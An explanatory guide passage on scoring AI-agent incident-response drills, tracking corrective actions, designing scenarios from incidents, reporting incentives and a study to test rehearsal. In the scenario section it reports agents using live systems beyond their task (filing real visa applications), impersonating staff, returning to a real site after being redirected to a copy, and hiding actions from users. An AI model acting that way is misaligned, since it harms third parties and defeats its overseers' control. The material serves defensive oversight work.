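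A company can check whether its evaluators agree by having them all score the same recording before the exercise. Warrington, Beeson and Bradford (2017), in *Inter-rater Agreement of End-of-shift Evaluations Based on a Single Encounter*, tested agreement this way on a large scale. They showed a lecture audience a scripted video of a trainee doctor and a patient and collected 324 evaluations. If the payments company's evaluators disagree about a recording, they can clarify which answers are acceptable before they score the exercise.

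System logs avoid some of these disagreements because they record when the alert appeared, when somebody sent the halt command and when the last record changed. Švábenský and colleagues scored completed tasks with a simple script, and their software took less than two minutes on an ordinary laptop to group teams that had worked in similar ways. One group had used the technical tools but forgotten to contact some of the key people. When exercises are scored by hand, participants can wait days or weeks for feedback and may have forgotten what they did by then. But logs don't record why an engineer waited half an hour, so somebody still has to ask her.

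Language models were less reliable. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to judge whether the teams' emails were well organised, suited to the reader and written in correct English. GPT-4o's typical error was 55% of the scale, no better than chance, and GPT-5.2's was 35%. The two instructors differed by 16% on the same measure. Newer models may do better, and a company can test its preferred model on old exercises that two people have already scored.

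### March and September

Suppose the payments company runs its scenario and a halt drill in March, and repeats both in September. The results are invented.

| Measure | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Timely and correct decisions | 9 of 16 (56%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Time to halt | 95 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Test agents confirmed stopped within an hour | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Unnecessary halts | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
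| Time to notify | 150 minutes | 140 minutes |

The results are weak evidence that the team has got better, although the difference looks big. At the speed of the agents in the scenario, halting them 55 minutes sooner would save 1,980 records from alteration (12 × 3 × 55).

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce the difference in decisions. The team made 32 decisions in all, 22 of them right and ten wrong. Suppose nothing really changed between March and September, and the ten mistakes fell at random among the 32 decisions. The chance that three or fewer would fall in September is:

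[C(16,3) × C(16,7) + C(16,2) × C(16,8) + C(16,1) × C(16,9) + C(16,0) × C(16,10)] ÷ C(32,10) ≈ 0.126

C(16,3) is the number of ways to choose three decisions from 16. An equally large difference in the other direction is just as likely, so the p-value is about 0.25. A team that hadn't changed would show a gap at least this big about a quarter of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, which would have taken 15 right answers in September.

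Even 0.25 is too favourable, because the test assumes that the decisions are independent. In March, one misunderstanding about who may stop the agents could have caused mistakes at both 09:00 and 10:15. In September, one well-informed player could have rescued several decisions. Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent decisions would contain the same information:

Effective number = number of decisions ÷ (1 + (number of decisions − 1) × correlation)

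If decisions in the same exercise have a modest correlation of 0.2, 16 decisions provide only as much information as four independent ones (16 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.2)), so the company would in effect be comparing four decisions with four.

The September team also knew the scenario. Anyone who attended in March would remember that the haulage firm's complaint mattered and that the agents' log was wrong. Some of the four extra correct decisions probably came from memory, and nobody can tell how many. It would be better to practise on one scenario and score the team on another that it hasn't seen. If the company has several teams, it can write two scenarios and start half the teams on each, so that a difference in difficulty between them doesn't look like progress.

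The times are no more conclusive, because the company measured each only once. The engineer on duty in September may have happened to be at her desk. A short halt drill every month would show how much the times normally vary and whether they were falling steadily. The times may also have fallen simply because the team became more willing to halt things. The increase in unnecessary halts suggests this, though it could also be chance.

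The company shouldn't tell its board that its response has improved by 25 percentage points, but that doesn't mean the exercises failed. It can act on the mistakes without statistics. If an engineer didn't know in March that she could pause the agents, that needed fixing, however the rest of the exercise went.

### A record of what needs fixing

*Corrective Action*, a page of US government advice, includes a table for recording faults, with columns for a description, the action or resources required, the justification, the priority, the person responsible, the due date and the status. However, the person responsible could write "complete" under status without showing that the fix works. TEMA's *Corrective Action Program*, from Tennessee's emergency management agency, adds that organisations should have a system for validating the actions they have carried out.

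The payments company could do this by adding columns for proof and a retest. Here is part of its record in early July.

| Fault | Owner | Due | Proof of the fix | Retest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The on-call engineer thought she needed permission to pause agents | Head of operations | 30 April | A signed rule giving her the authority | Unannounced night drill, 12 May: she paused the test agents without phoning anyone | Closed |
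| The monitor missed the haulage firm's records | Head of monitoring | 31 May | An updated list of monitored records | 9 June: a tester changed a dummy record for the firm, and no alert appeared | Open |
| Forty agents could use the same credential | Head of security | 30 June | A list showing a separate credential for each agent | 14 July: block one credential and check that only one agent stops | Open |

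All three owners did what they promised by the due date, so an ordinary status column would show three completed actions. The company should count only one, because an action is closed only when a new test passes. Somebody had updated the monitoring list, for example, but the test on 9 June showed that the change didn't work. Somebody other than the owner should run the test.

A fix can also work at first and then lapse. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) describes a workplace that had failed to keep a proper inventory of certain chemicals. It introduced a better log and told a supervisor to review and sign it after every tenth entry. This worked at first, but an audit found that the supervisor had stopped doing these reviews after a few months. So the payments company should repeat important retests, perhaps every six months. It should also name a new owner for a fix when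 the current one leaves, since the Iranian managers complained that frequent turnover kept knowledge from reaching their successors.

When a fault is too expensive to fix, a senior manager should sign a statement accepting the risk and set a date to reconsider it. The record should mark the fault "accepted" rather than "closed", so that nobody assumes it has been fixed.

### Turning incidents into scenarios

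Savoia and colleagues reviewed 90 after-action reports on the H1N1 flu pandemic and three hurricanes to find problems that health systems had in common. They argue that an exercise can substitute for a real emergency only if it represents what could happen in one, so its scenario should include such problems.

A company's own near misses are the best place to start, partly because it can use them immediately, while incidents elsewhere can take months to become public. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists when several AI-agent incidents happened and when they were disclosed. For seven of them, disclosure came one to eight months after the event, with a median of three. One of these, which the paper labels a failed abort, happened in January 2026 and became public in September.

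Organisers can turn a near miss into a scenario by working out what stopped it from getting worse and removing that. If an agent found an open route to the internet but didn't use it, the agent in the scenario does use it. If an engineer happened to notice something odd while working late, the engineer in the scenario goes home earlier and doesn't see it.

Other organisations' incidents can suggest problems that the organisers wouldn't have thought of. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. The payments company could write a scenario in which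 the test version of its payroll system fails to load and an agent uses the live one. The security alarms may not go off in this scenario, because nothing has broken in.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) discusses a test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that didn't exist, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one twice. Trajectory's report also mentions a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. The agents' return to the live site and the manager's absence would both make good injects, since a team may relax once it has moved the agents somewhere safe, and few scenarios include an ordinary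 absence.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It scores overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) separately from deception, and 25 of the cases involve both. Scenarios should therefore sometimes include an agent that hides what it has done. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because it leaves out incidents in which the agent acted by mistake.

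Real incidents can also serve as retests. If the on-call engineer pauses a misbehaving agent without phoning anyone, that is better evidence than a drill that she knows she is allowed to. If she phones her manager first, the company should reopen the action item. It should score real incidents and near misses on the same five measures as its exercises, and leave blank any measure it can't work out.

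The company has to keep the evidence from an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and browser history. The company has these records for its own agents, or can ask its supplier for them, but it may lose them if it wipes everything while halting an agent. NIST lists evidence collection as an area for future work, so for now each company has to decide what to keep.

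### Blame, lawyers and competitors

People will hide near misses if reporting them leads to punishment. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the White House's AI task force told companies in October 2026 to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This might make companies report sooner, but it could also make an engineer more reluctant to tell her own company that she ignored an alert. Managers can reduce the risk by keeping exercise scores out of performance reviews and by treating concealment as worse than an honest mistake.

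An honest after-action report can also be used in court against the company that wrote it. If the payments company writes in March that 40 agents share a credential, and someone suffers a loss because of it in June, the report is evidence that the company knew of the fault. Its lawyers may prefer a vague report, which is little use to the person who has to fix the fault.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends that policymakers pilot safe harbour arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The US government may be moving this way. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's news page, says the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Victims might still be able to sue. A company that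 reports a fault and then ignores it for a year doesn't deserve protection, so safe harbour could require that a corrective action is under way and has not missed its deadline.

Competition is another reason for secrecy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but it is unclear how the companies use it. A finding that a company's staff took five hours to stop its agents doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

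The Frontier Model Forum (2026) thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than formal reporting, while GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include them. A regulator that received every odd log entry would struggle to find the important ones, but voluntary sharing would let the Forum's members choose what to disclose. GovAI notes that, according to Californian officials, even the break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports of near misses in which an agent got past a safeguard, and leave the rest to voluntary channels.

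The voluntary channel could be anonymous. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats anonymity as a separate choice from whether reporting is compulsory. But anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in most industries, because so few companies develop the most powerful models that a description of an incident may identify the company responsible.

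Scores cause problems once they become targets. If a manager's bonus depends on time to halt, she can shorten that time by holding drills when her best engineer is on duty, or by telling everyone to halt before checking whether a halt is needed. Letting someone outside the team choose the date prevents selective scheduling, and counting unnecessary halts reveals whether people are halting too readily.

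### Should companies publish their results?

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. Companies have even more freedom in reporting exercises, because outsiders usually don't know that one has taken place.

The best argument for publishing results is that nobody can tell whether a result is good until many organisations have used the same measures. Taking 40 minutes to halt a system, for example, might be excellent or terrible. Savoia and colleagues call for common benchmarks in public health, but don't expect American agencies to develop them without federal direction and support. Publishing would also let customers and other companies learn from faults they might share.

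Neely is more optimistic that companies will publish voluntarily. He points out that insurers paid for safety records in shipping and electrical goods long before governments required them, and that no regulator made Trajectory or Epoch publish anything. But he thinks Trajectory was open because it knew that Epoch would publish its own account. An exercise usually has no outside victim who could publish a separate account, so a company can keep a bad result secret.

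The case against publishing results is strongest for faults a company hasn't fixed. A report that its monitor misses certain records would help a criminal, and perhaps an AI agent that can search the web. Published scores would also encourage companies to choose easy scenarios, and readers would compare results from exercises that had little in common.

Showing the results to outside auditors avoids most of these problems. Auditors can see faults before the company has fixed them, attend drills and judge whether a scenario was hard enough. But the company usually pays them and decides whether to rehire them, and the public has to trust their account of what they saw.

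It is probably best to give auditors all the scores and the full corrective-action record straight away, and to give the public a summary. The company would publish how many exercises it had held, how many corrective actions it had closed and how long the others had been open. It would describe each fault publicly only after the fix had passed a retest. A company that left faults open for years would then have to disclose the delay, but attackers would not learn what the unfixed faults were.

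### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could test whether rehearsal works by randomizing when on-call teams at several companies start rehearsing, as the Scottish maternity units did with their training. Half the teams in each company could start in January and the other half in July.

In May and June, before the second half of the teams began rehearsing, every team would face four drills it hadn't seen. The drill writers shouldn't know what the teams had rehearsed, and the evaluators shouldn't know which teams had rehearsed. The researchers would also compare how the two halves handled real alerts from January to June, including how often they halted something harmless.

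The number of teams depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, a rule of thumb is:

Teams in each half ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

The research on debriefs found average effects of about 0.7 standard deviations, but mostly on tasks that people repeated soon afterwards, so 0.5 is a safer guess. At that effect size, the study would need 64 teams in each half, or 128 in all, if each team does one drill. Four drills measure each team more reliably, so the study would need fewer teams. If the correlation between a team's results in different drills is 0.5, the number needed is multiplied by (1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 4, or 0.625, which gives 40 teams in each half, or 80 in all. If the true effect were only 0.3, the study would need more than 220 teams, even with four drills each.

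The researchers would then follow all the teams for another year and check whether those with better drill scores handled real incidents and near misses better. They would need about 85 teams with at least one real event to score to have the same chance of detecting a fairly weak correlation of 0.3. About 100 teams would be a sensible minimum, to allow for dropouts. If half the teams had no real event during the year, the researchers would have to follow them for longer or recruit about twice as many.

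The study needs both parts. Experienced engineers may do well in both drills and real incidents for reasons other than rehearsal, so a correlation alone wouldn't show that exercises help, though it would show whether drill scores are worth collecting. If the teams that rehearsed did better in the drills but no better with real alerts, the exercises would mainly have improved their performance in drills.

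The design's main weakness is that teams in the same company talk to each other, so those waiting until July could learn from those that began in January. Randomly assigning whole companies would prevent this, but there aren't enough AI developers for that, so the study would have to include many companies that only use agents.

A company with a dozen on-call teams couldn't run the study alone, but nine such companies could run it together if they agreed to use the same measures and let an outside group see how their teams performed in real incidents.
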